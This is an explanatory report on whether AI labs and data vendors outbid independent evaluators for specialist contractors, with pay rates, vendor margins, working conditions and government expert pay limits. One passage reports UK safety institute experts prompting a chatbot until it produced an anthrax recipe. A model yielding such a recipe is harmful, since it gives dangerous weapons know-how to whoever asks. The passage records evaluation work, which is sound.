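# How competition from AI labs for specialist contractors affects independent AI evaluation

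## Who buys specialists' time, and what for

Companies that build large AI models, usually called AI labs, pay physicians, lawyers, scientists and engineers to help train and test those models. These specialists mostly work as expert contractors, paid by the hour, day or task rather than as employees. Independent evaluators, which are government institutes and nonprofits that test other organizations' models, also need specialists. For example, judging whether a chatbot's advice about chest pain would harm a patient takes medical knowledge that computer scientists usually lack.

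Labs have far more money than evaluators do, so they may be getting the best specialists, and outside checks on AI may be worse as a result. This suspicion combines several claims, some much easier to support than others. They are easier to separate once it is clear what each buyer wants from an hour of a specialist's time.

### The buyers

Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta get much of this labour through data vendors, which recruit and screen contractors and resell their work. Kim (2026), in *Mercor*, profiles one of the largest vendors and lists rivals that compete for many of the same customers, including Surge AI, Scale AI, Turing, micro1 and Handshake. The profile was written by an investor, so its forecasts should be treated with caution, but it is a good guide to what vendors sell.

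For a training example, a contractor writes a question and the answer an ideal model would give, and the model learns to imitate that answer. Preference ranking takes less writing. The contractor ranks several model answers to one question, and those rankings train a second model to predict what people prefer. A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer, so a partly right answer can earn partial credit. It usually comes with a reference answer, which is treated as correct during scoring. Vendors also build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tickets and files where a model practises a job and is scored on the outcome, and sell red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful or unsafe behaviour.

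Rubrics matter because most professional work has no automatic test. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网 on these contractors, contrasts their work with programming, where a computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, and labs have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write rubrics for grading them.

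Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have much less to spend. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $10 million this year. The reporter watched four of the British institute's experts send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Someone with software skills can extract such a recipe, but judging whether it would work takes a different kind of specialist.

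Among nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the clearest example of a buyer of experts' time. It mostly buys human baselines, which are measurements of how well or how fast people do a task, for comparison with a model's performance. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement from early 2025, explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, so it needs skilled people to do the task against the clock without help from a language model. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, or up to 568 hours of work. These attempts were used not to train models but to provide a human reference point for claims such as "this system can do a day's engineering".

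### One physician's hour, sold twice

*Physician (Generalist) is no longer accepting applications*, a page from the vendor Mercor, describes the work a board-certified physician might do. She might write up a case from her practice, with the symptoms, lab results and scans, and add the reference answer a senior doctor would give. She might grade a model's diagnostic reasoning, checking whether it lists the possible diseases in a sensible order or fixes on the first one. She might also flag advice that is correct by the textbook but wrong for a particular patient, who has a second illness or cannot get the drug.

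The specialist's time is then used to train the model. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) follows Alice Chiao, a former teacher of emergency medicine at Stanford, who does this work for Mercor. She and her colleagues agree on a rubric and use it to grade the model's responses, and training then pushes the model towards answers that earn good grades. This improves the lab's product, though the physician may not learn which lab it is. A contractor in the 凤凰网 feature, who goes by Katya, heard only of "the client". Mercor's page promises physicians that each project listing will name the client, so practice probably varies.

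The same hour could instead go to building a test. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a medical safety benchmark with 100 core cases across 10 specialties and 1,000 variants of them. Each case has a long list of actions a doctor could plausibly take next. Specialists rate how far each action's benefit outweighs its harm and how severe the harm would be, so a model loses marks for omitting a necessary step as well as for recommending a dangerous one. The benchmark has 4,249 actions and 12,747 ratings, or three ratings per action. A physician might produce a few dozen of these ratings in an hour. The researchers used the cases to test 45 language models and four clinical search-and-answer systems.

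This work produces public findings. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises results for 20 models and the four clinical systems, reports that recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A regulator can use these findings, as can a hospital deciding whether to buy.

Specialists use nearly the same skills whether they work for AI labs or independent evaluators, and sometimes they produce nearly the same thing. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' grading criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used those criteria, 41,180 in all, to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Expert work that OpenAI released thus became an outside check on a competitor. Specialists' work for a lab can therefore be useful to others,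 but the lab decides what to release, and in this case an OpenAI model also did the grading.

### What outbidding requires

A lab or vendor outbids an evaluator for an expert when both want that person, the person lacks time for both, and pay decides the choice. Unless all three are true, the evaluator has not been outbid for that expert, however large the gap in rates.

Vendors and independent evaluators compete for specialists only if they want the same people. A vendor that wanted thousands of competent general practitioners would not compete with a safety institute that wanted four anthrax experts. There is some evidence of overlap at the top. A Mercor product manager told Fast Company Middle East that the company now sometimes looks for "named individuals" because so few people in the world meet the bar, and that software engineers need a rare programming language or very strong competition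 scores to get work. Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, says in *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* that it serves both leading labs and research institutions, including for red-teaming and expert evaluation. But METR's advertisement asked for a paid sample task and no credentials. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its contractors had an average of about five years' relevant experience, which describes solid engineers but not obviously people a vendor would track down by name.

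Vendor work does not always fill the time a specialist has available. Sara Kubik, a lawyer with her own practice, told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that she trains AI in slow months and has worked for three companies. Someone with that schedule could presumably work for an evaluator too. Fortune (2026) reports that some Mercor contractors work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, and a conflict would arise with the second group. Vendor work also stops and starts. Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and her managers then cancelled it. Gaps like that leave specialists free to work for other buyers, if those buyers can move quickly.

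The conflict could get worse, however, because evaluators are asking specialists for longer stretches of time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models now do most of them, and calls for longer tasks. A lawyer who can grade answers between clients could not do a forty-hour baseline that way.

The remaining explanation is pay. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour to some lawyers, so money probably plays some part. But Chiao says she works with Mercor because patients will consult AI anyway and she wants the answers to be safe. Her case suggests that pay does not always decide where experts work, which weakens the argument for evaluators outbidding vendors. Yet her concern for safety, which should have favoured an independent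 evaluator, led her to a vendor. If many experts think as she does, evaluators could match the vendors' rates and still fail to recruit them.

Evaluators can also end up short of experts without anyone turning them down. In a comment under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors says that the team had spent more than $150,000 on baselines and made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are so expensive. METR never tried to buy the hours that more tasks would have required, so it didn't lose them to a rival. Labs might still be part of the cause, if their demand has raised experts' rates and a fixed budget now buys less of their time. Mercor's chief executive puts that demand at three to four times what his company can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister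 på att träna AI*, though his company sells experts' time and so has an interest in presenting it as scarce.

### From the offer to the finding

A lab that outbids an evaluator for a specialist harms the evaluation only if the better offer leads the specialist to choose the lab, the loss weakens the evaluator's panel, and the weaker panel checks the model less reliably. Any of these steps can fail. An evaluator that loses one cardiologist may hire another just as good, and a slightly weaker panel may reach the same verdict, particularly where the model's errors are obvious.

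Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give the last step a formal shape. They write a model's score on a benchmark as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from leaked questions, for instance), ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark. If σ² is the variance of the noise, scores scatter around true quality with variance Var(ξ) + σ²/B². Halve the validity and the random part of the variance goes up fourfold. Validity, in their model, comes from questions pitched close to the limit of what the best systems can do, since a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, cannot tell them apart. As models improve, fewer people can write such questions, and the cost of each one climbs ever more steeply.

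That steep climb is an assumption, which Esposito and Zhang support with micro1's pay records for over 1,000 professionals. In those records, the hardest quarter of tasks carried a pay premium about 28 percentage points above the easiest. It is believable that hard judgment costs more. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, builds problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. But the paper does not compare labs with independent evaluators, so it does not establish whether the evaluators are the ones who go without specialists.

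An evaluation can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to its experts. Outside evaluations of the leading models typically happen when the developer agrees to them or pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Developers have also reportedly limited what evaluators can see. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators with employee-like access. Until that happens, even an excellent panel may have only a limited view of the model.

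Evaluators may also find ways to use fewer expert hours. *No-Harm-Jury* uses a group of language models to do the judging that physicians did for NOHARM. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) proposes that independent professionals design the criteria and validate automated judges, which do most of the grading. It argues that professionals are needed because regulators rarely have the knowledge to write the criteria themselves. This approach would still require a panel of professionals, but a smaller one that is easier to recruit.

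### Contractors and staff

Much of the public complaint about labs taking evaluators' talent concerns salaried researchers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the UK institute pays policy and legal staff far less than the labs' European offices do. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worries about labs drawing professors and students out of universities.

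The market for full-time staff differs from the market for contractors. A researcher who takes a full-time job at a lab normally can't also work for an evaluator, whereas a contractor can split a week between the two. The lab may also offer staff shares in the company. Staff design and run the tests, while contractors supply the medical ratings or the timed attempts. Evidence that CAISI struggles to hire engineers is therefore little help in judging whether a dermatologist would do ten hours of work for it.

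Even among staff, pay isn't the whole explanation. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that her organisation could raise the money it needed but was short of talent, while offering salaries of up to $503,000. Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, joined the institute instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

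### What direct evidence would look like

The best evidence would be an evaluator's hiring record showing whom it approached, what pay it offered, who declined, and what they did with the time instead. A contractor's account of turning down an evaluator to work for a vendor would also help, as would an experiment in which an evaluator randomly varied the pay it offered and recorded who accepted.

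A limited search found nothing of the kind, nor any public statement by an evaluator that it had lost contractors to a lab or vendor. This is weak evidence that no such losses have occurred, because evaluators depend on labs for access and so have some reason not to disclose them.

The closest evidence comes from a METR (2026) study of whether AI tools speed up experienced software developers. METR paid 57 developers to work on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. It found developers harder to recruit and keep than in its earlier study. Many did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for that reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks probably added to the problem.

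METR has said publicly that specialists turned down its work, mainly because of the ban on using AI and probably also because of the pay. It does not mention labs or vendors as rivals for the developers' time in its report. The lower pay rate coincided with better AI tools and a mostly new group of developers, so its separate effect is hard to measure. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay.

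## What AI labs and data vendors offer

How much METR lost by cutting its pay from $150 an hour to $50 depends partly on what its developers could have earned elsewhere. One alternative is work for data vendors, who publish many of their rates, but the figures measure different things. Some are the highest rate in a single job advertisement, others are averages across thousands of contractors, and a few are what one person remembers earning.

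### Hourly rates by field

In October 2026, Bloomberg reported some of the highest rates, and PYMNTS relayed them. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed-matter physics (the study of solids and liquids), and up to $120 for software engineers. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives the same three figures as maximums for particular openings. EconoTimes probably relied on Bloomberg's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the figures.

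Mercor's own advertisements offer a partial check on these rates. Mercor's *Machine Learning Expert*, which was open to applicants in October 2026, lists $70 to $120 an hour for comparable projects. The top of that range matches Bloomberg's figure for software engineers, though the advertisement is for people who build machine-learning systems, not for programmers in general. Mercor's *Expert Model Trainer*, from about mid-2025, lists $50 to $140 an hour for doctors, lawyers, academics, journalists and financial analysts. A few attorneys may well earn $400 an hour on an unusual project, but a lawyer who answered the general advertisement could expect $140 at most.

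Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for would-be contractors, lists pay for expert work at $75 to $200 an hour, possibly more. Mercor wrote the guide to attract applicants, so it had little reason to understate the range. Rates of up to $250 for dermatologists and $60 to $70 for people with biology doctorates have circulated, but they are unconfirmed because no vendor's advertisement supports them.

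Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These figures come from an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, summarised in Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). The 24-fold gap between the doctors' rate and the Tagalog rate mixes a difference in country with a difference in training. Outlier's cardiologists design complex heart cases and rank a model's answers to them, and nothing suggests that the Tagalog work takes a medical degree. It is therefore doubtful that this is all the same work, as Cook calls it in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*.

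Experts' training doesn't fully explain the rates either. According to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor pays poets $150 an hour, more than the top of its general range for doctors and lawyers. Few poets could charge that elsewhere. Rates probably depend on what a lab wants its model to learn next as well as on what the expert normally earns.

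Averages are lower than the headline rates. EconoTimes gives $110 an hour as Mercor's average for October 2026, and a 2026 profile of Mercor by the investment research firm Sacra cites earlier company disclosures of more than $85. Individual contractors didn't necessarily get a raise in that time, since the average also goes up when a vendor takes on more physicians and fewer copywriters.

Mercor's guide gives a much lower average of $31 an hour for AI trainers at all companies in early 2026. Mercor compiled this average from job boards, and it includes people who tag images or check transcripts for $12 to $25 an hour. Mercor estimates that only about the top tenth of trainers reach $100 an hour. The $31 and $110 figures can both be right because they cover different groups, but the $31 is not a useful benchmark for a specialist weighing an offer.

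Contractors' own accounts would be the best test of these figures, but few mention a rate. Most of the workers in the 凤凰网 feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. Katya saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and applied weeks later when a message invited her to. She describes her eventual pay only as good. Infobae reports that a designer who labelled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended, and that the same work reappeared days later under another name at $16.

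| Work | Hourly rate | Kind of figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | Advertisement | October 2026 | PYMNTS, from Bloomberg |
| Physicians in the US | up to $180 | Advertisement (Outlier) | November 2026 | Infobae |
| Condensed-matter physicists | up to $170 | Advertisement | October 2026 | PYMNTS, from Bloomberg |
| Experts in many fields | $50 to $140 | Advertisement (Mercor) | about mid-2025 | Mercor |
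| Software engineers | up to $120 | Advertisement | October 2026 | PYMNTS, from Bloomberg |
| Machine-learning practitioners | $70 to $120 | Advertisement (Mercor) | October 2026 | Mercor |
| Swahili work in Tanzania | up to $12.50 | Advertisement (Outlier) | November 2026 | Infobae |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines | up to $7.50 | Advertisement (Outlier) | November 2026 | Infobae |
| Poets | $150 | Company statement | undated | Conversations with Tyler |
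| All Mercor contractors | $110 | Company average | October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| All Mercor contractors | above $85 | Company average | earlier, undated | Sacra |
| AI trainers at all companies | $31 | Average from job boards | early 2026 | Mercor |
| Video labelling for Meta | $21, later $16 | Worker's report | undated | Infobae |

Most people with a professional qualification in the United States would probably be offered between $70 and $200 an hour. The $400 an hour advertised for attorneys is a poor guide to what lawyers in general can get.

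### From the lab's budget to the contractor's pay

A contractor's rate starts with a lab's budget for human data. Each of the major labs was spending roughly $1 billion a year on such data in 2025, according to Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, who takes the figure from TIME. Out of that budget the lab pays the vendor a bill rate for each hour of an expert's time. The vendor keeps a share, and what remains is the contractor's pay rate. If m is the vendor's share of the bill, then

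pay rate = bill rate × (1 − m)

Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue, so Mercor's share, m, is between 0.3 and 0.4. Kim separately estimates it at about 0.35. Using Sacra's range, a lab would pay $157 to $183 an hour for a contractor earning the average rate of $110. For an attorney earning $400 an hour, the lab would pay $571 to $667, though Mercor might accept a smaller share for someone that rare.

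A vendor's markup on a contractor's pay is larger than its share of the bill, though the two are easy to confuse. A vendor that keeps 35% of the bill adds about 54% to what the contractor gets. An evaluator that recruits experts directly avoids this cost but has to find, screen and pay them itself.

The estimates that Mercor keeps about a third of what customers spend fit with what the company has disclosed. In October 2025 Mercor said it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million a year. If that was 65% of what customers spent, they were spending about $840 million a year, the figure in Kim. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that the payout had grown to more than $4 million a day by August 2026. The same calculation then gives about $2.25 billion a year, between the $2 billion that Sacra estimates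 for June and the $3 billion for October. Most of these numbers probably originate with Mercor or its investors, so they may share the same errors.

Contractors seem to have little say in their pay. Mercor sets the rate for each project according to the scope and depth of the work, and its advertisements don't invite applicants to name a price. The plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor*, a lawsuit in Texas, allege that Mercor sets workers' rates and controls their hours. They argue that the lawyers, doctors and engineers who work for it are employees wrongly classed as contractors. No court has yet ruled on these claims, which Infobae reported.

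A vendor can also lower a rate by closing one project and opening another. AI Productivity, a site that summarises technology news, describes how Mercor replaced a project named Musen, which had about 5,000 workers, with a lower-paid one. This may be the project on which the designer's pay fell from $21 to $16 an hour. Mercor told the workers that the new project would offer steadier work and more hours a week. That could have raised someone's weekly income if the extra hours materialised, but a contractor on $16 would have to work more than 26 hours to earn what 20 hours paid at $21.

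### How much labs spend through vendors

Vendors usually describe their size in annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. By that measure, Mercor grew from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million a year later, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion in October 2026, according to Sacra. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, posted gross sales figures of $250 million for the latest month, from more than 100 customers. That is $3 billion annualized, which matches Sacra's October figure.

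For a company growing this fast, annualized revenue is much larger than what customers have spent so far. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* cites financial documents that put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. If contractors received their usual share of the $614 million, Mercor paid them between $370 million and $430 million.

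Mercor's competitors are also large. The Information reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January. Investors expect the growth to continue. In November 2026 they put $750 million into Mercor at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

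Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that ordinary companies as well as AI labs now buy Mercor's help to evaluate AI agents and train their own models, and that the same network of experts serves both. Hospitals and insurers may soon offer work to a cardiologist in that network, as OpenAI might, so competition for specialists could continue even if labs cut their budgets.

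Foody gains if people believe his claim that demand for experts is three to four times supply, because that belief supports higher bill rates and attracts investors. Even so, Mercor's average pay rose from about $85 to $110, which is consistent with a shortage. PYMNTS's report that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific is also consistent with one, and suggests that other platforms are recruiting experts too.

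Other evidence doesn't fit so well with a general shortage of experts. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants, and people with doctorates complain on Reddit that they can't get a contract. A company short of experts would presumably accept more of them. Mercor's pay for labelling video also seems to have gone down. A shortage is more believable in a few narrow specialties, where labs need knowledge that few people have, so it would be a mistake to apply Foody's ratio to every doctor or engineer.

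### Mercor's offer to human baseliners

Mercor also recruits baseliners, who attempt the tasks to provide a human baseline. It asks for at least three years of machine-learning experience, which can include time in a PhD programme, according to *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, a copy of the advertisement on another job site, aitrainer.work. Applicants must have attended a top-100 university or worked at a leading technology company. They also need deep practical skill in at least one area, such as reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) or training language models from scratch.

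Each baseliner works alone on a research task with a fixed limit on time and computing power. Mercor provides the computing. Baseliners record their screens throughout and fill in a questionnaire before and after. The first attempt is a trial, and those who pass must commit to at least 20 hours a week. They may attempt each task only once. Unlike METR's baseliners, they may use AI coding assistants, so the result measures a person working with AI.

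The advertisement doesn't name the client, which could be a lab that wants these measurements for its own models or an independent evaluator buying them through a vendor. Some of the hours Mercor buys from baseliners may therefore go to independent evaluation.

The copy lists the pay as $82.50 per task at the top of the page but $82.50 an hour further down, in a passage that looks like the site's standard text. The site's general advice isn't reliable for this job. It describes minimum hours as rare, although this job requires at least 20 a week, and is inconsistent about whether Mercor interviews applicants.

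The $82.50 is more likely to be an hourly rate than a flat fee, since it would fall within the $70 to $120 that Mercor advertises for machine-learning work. A flat $82.50 for an eight-hour attempt, the length RE-Bench used, would come to about $10 an hour, which few people with these qualifications would accept. Mercor might also pay a flat fee for the trial and an hourly rate afterwards. Only the original advertisement could confirm the terms.

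### Getting hired

Getting into Mercor's network takes little time, but getting paid work can take months. For the machine-learning advertisement, an applicant sends a résumé and talks to an AI interviewer, which takes about 20 minutes in total. Mercor checks the applicant's background and adds successful candidates to a pool, but it doesn't send acceptances or rejections for the pool. When a suitable project begins, Mercor invites people to a specific listing that gives the rate and hours. Mercor tells applicants that an invitation can come within a week or take several months.

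Bianet reports that AI interviewers on these platforms not only discuss the applicant's field but also count filler words, measure speaking speed, and treat pacing and pronunciation as signs of logical thinking. An excellent mathematician who speaks haltingly could therefore do badly. Katya had a better experience with an interviewer that seemed to have read her résumé and asked specific questions about it, according to 凤凰网.

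Many platforms then require more tests. Mercor advises newcomers to set aside two to three hours for onboarding and initial assessments, but doesn't say whether platforms pay for that time. Mercor also doesn't accept people in the United States on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign workers, or on STEM OPT, a work permit for recent science and engineering graduates. These restrictions exclude many foreign engineers and scientists who would otherwise qualify.

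### Monitoring, time limits and cancellation

Katya's contract required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. In *How AI training company Mercor, valued at $10B in 2025*, Dzieza identifies the software as Insightful and calls it invasive. The 凤凰网 feature includes a translation of Dzieza's reporting. The *White* lawsuit alleges that Mercor used Insightful to watch contractors' screens and deducted hours before paying them.

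Monitoring also creates records that someone can steal. Bianet reports that contractors filed several class-action lawsuits against Mercor in April 2026, after a security breach exposed recorded interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers. A physician or lawyer who keeps patient or client files on the same machine has more to lose from a leaked screenshot than most people. Some specialists may turn down vendor work for this reason, even at $200 an hour, though no count exists of how many have.

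Time limits on tasks can reduce pay even if the hourly rate stays the same. Bianet interviewed Victoria, a communications expert who used a pseudonym and worked on a leading lab's project. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled at about the same time. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but she billed a total of three hours in her last two weeks. She spent much of the remaining time refreshing her screen for new tasks, without pay.

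Victoria's account is one person's, and a communications expert is easier to replace than an anthrax specialist. A vendor that struggled to find experts in a field would have less reason to take on three times as many as it needed, so the experts evaluators most want may get steadier work than she did.

Even so, Mercor doesn't promise steady work. In its advertisements for both specialists and generalists, it reserves the right to extend, shorten or end projects early. Katya lost her first project this way. Her second offer came on a Sunday evening, with an online training session 45 minutes after she signed the contract. According to 凤凰网, she accepted because she was afraid of losing work again, and worked until she had to sleep.

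Working longer for a vendor doesn't guarantee more notice. Deniz, another of Bianet's interviewees, worked for two years on a project for the Russian search company Yandex before he and his 30-person team learned by email that it had ended. Yandex pays experts much less than Mercor or Outlier but has a reputation for stability. Some experts evidently accept lower pay for steadier work, which could help an evaluator that can promise it.

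Large customers can also stop work suddenly. Sacra reports that Meta paused all its projects with Mercor while investigating the security breach. Labs and other model builders account for about 90% of Mercor's revenue, and a single project can have more than 5,000 contractors, so one customer's decision can leave thousands of people without work.

Outlier's terms give the company even more control. It can withhold payment while it investigates a contractor's work and keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation, according to Cook. It can also close an account immediately, for any reason. Posada found the same wording on closures in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, Scale AI's older platform for labelling images, Infobae reports. A physician paid $180 an hour therefore accepts much the same conditions as someone who was paid a few dollars a day to label street photographs.

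Contractors have begun to challenge these practices in court. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. Bianet reports that the complaints included unpaid time spent waiting for tasks. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval but had not made a final decision by 17 November 2026. Infobae reports that up to about $4.2 million of the settlement would go to lawyers.

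### Referral rewards and outside work

Vendors pay their contractors to recruit colleagues. Under Mercor's scheme, a contractor receives 20% of what the new recruit earns, up to four times the hourly rate of the recruit's first job. If r is that rate and h is the hours the recruit works at it, the contractor reaches the limit when

0.2 × r × h = 4 × r

which gives h = 20, whatever the rate. Someone who refers a machine-learning engineer on $120 an hour would collect $480 after the engineer had worked 20 hours. The older advertisement for experts in many fields offers up to $560, which is four times its top rate of $140.

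These rewards could help vendors a good deal in recruiting rare specialists. A vendor with two experts in an obscure branch of chemistry can pay them to refer a third, since they probably know most of the others in their field. The vendor risks little, because it pays nothing if the recruit never gets work and the reward is worth four hours' pay.

Mercor's public advertisements don't prohibit contractors from working for others, including independent evaluators. Mercor advises them to use two or three platforms at once, so that work from one can fill gaps in another. The contracts may be stricter. The baseliner advertisement includes a confidentiality agreement, which would limit what a contractor could tell an evaluator about the tasks. Mercor also states that its projects won't involve confidential information from a contractor's employer or clients, so a hospital doctor can in principle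 take the work without disclosing anything about patients.

The hours that vendors ask for may be more of a barrier to evaluation work than their contracts. Someone with a full-time job can hardly give Mercor 20 hours a week of baselining and still have a free week for an evaluator. Smaller commitments leave more time, and Mercor's own figures suggest that most are smaller. The Star reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of $4 million a day, which comes to about $930 per person per week. That is eight and a half hours' work at $110 an hour, or 11 hours at the older average of $85. Both are below the 15 to 20 hours a week in the advertisement for experts in many fields.

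This calculation is rough because the two averages come from different months than the payout, and some contractors may have worked only a day or two in the week. It also doesn't show whether people chose to work short weeks or Mercor had no more work for them. But the average contractor apparently has time for other work, which counts against the idea that vendors use up all the hours experts can spare.

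### The effective hourly rate

An advertised rate applies only to the hours that the vendor pays for. The effective hourly rate also counts the hours that it doesn't:

effective hourly rate = (pay rate × paid hours) ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

If a contractor is paid $100 an hour for 20 hours of work and spends another five unpaid hours on screening, training and waiting, they earn $2,000 for 25 hours, or $80 an hour.

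Screening and training usually come at the start of a project, so they reduce a contractor's effective hourly pay more when the project is short. Suppose a specialist on $100 an hour spends three unpaid hours on assessments. Her effective rate is about $97 if the project lasts for 100 paid hours, but about $77 if the client cancels after ten. The worst case is Katya's, where a project stops after two days and the contractor has to start again on another.

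Waiting for tasks can reduce effective hourly pay more, because it recurs every week. Victoria didn't disclose her rate or count the hours she spent refreshing her screen, but someone paid $100 an hour who waited five hours for three hours of paid work would make $37.50 an hour. Unpaid overruns have a similar effect. If each task should take an hour, and one in five runs slightly over and earns nothing, a contractor paid $100 an hour makes about $80 an hour.

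Unpaid time costs some specialists more than others. A lawyer in a slow month may have no other work to do while she waits for a task, whereas a surgeon who gives up a paid shift loses several hundred dollars. Experts with the best alternatives therefore have the most reason to ask how many hours a vendor will pay for. As EconoTimes points out, advertisements don't show how consistently contractors get paid hours, and Mercor doesn't publish figures for unpaid hours. Bonuses aside, the advertised rate is the most a contractor can earn per hour of vendor work.

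## What government safety institutes can pay

A government body can hire a specialist directly for a few days or months, or buy a service from a supplier that finds the specialists and sets its own prices. Specialists hired directly are subject to official pay limits and receive a known, fairly low rate. A supplier can charge the government far more per hour, but public records rarely show how much of that the specialist receives.

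### Direct engagement in the United States

An American agency can appoint a specialist under 5 U.S.C. 3109 if Congress has authorised the agency to use that law. The appointment is either for up to a year or intermittent, with no regular schedule. *Expert and Consultant Pay*, a fact sheet from the federal personnel office (OPM), explains the terms. Unlike a vendor's contractor, the appointee becomes a federal employee.

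Pay for any one day can't exceed the daily rate for GS-15, step 10, the top of the main federal salary scale. The limit excludes locality pay, a supplement for federal staff in expensive areas. To get the daily rate, an agency divides the annual salary by 2,087 hours and multiplies by eight. For 2026 the calculation is

$164,301 ÷ 2,087 = $78.73 an hour

$78.73 × 8 = $629.84 a day

A second limit, on pay over two weeks, comes to $6,298.40, or ten days at the maximum.

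The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the American safety institute, CAISI, so its rates are the best guide to what CAISI could offer. NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) has the same maximum of $629.84, but most appointees probably get less. NIST suggests starting people at the first step of their grade, which is $484.48 a day ($60.56 an hour) for GS-15 and $348.56 a day ($43.57 an hour) for GS-13, the lowest grade on its chart. Managers can offer more to match a documented private-sector salary, but a physician who earned Mercor's average of $110 an hour could still get no more than $78.73 an hour.

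The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, pays an expert on a daily rate the same amount however long the day is, according to its *Expert and consultant pay*. The department considers this usually good for management, because most appointees work more than eight hours. At the maximum rate, a ten-hour day pays $62.98 an hour. The rule could also favour the expert, since a four-hour day would pay $157.46 an hour, but a manager who regularly planned half-days at full pay would probably have to justify it.

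Congress can authorise a higher rate for a particular agency. The limit also doesn't cover services an agency buys by contract, so CAISI could pay a firm much more than $78.73 for an hour of someone's time. Experts can work unpaid if they waive their pay in writing, but the Department of Commerce accepts this only for part-time or occasional work lasting a few weeks.

The maximum has risen slowly, by 14% in five years and only 1% in the last year. It was $550.48 a day in 2021, according to NIST's *2021 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2021), and $623.60 in 2025, according to NIST's *2025 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2025). Mercor's average rose by up to 29% in less time, though some of that may come from hiring more physicians.

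### The European Commission's fees

The European Commission pays its outside experts €450 a day, or €56.25 an hour for an eight-hour day, with time rounded to the nearest half-day, according to its *Contracts*. Experts who travel can also claim €168 a night for accommodation and €113 a day for meals and local transport. Some experts get no fee, including former EU staff who receive an allowance from the EU.

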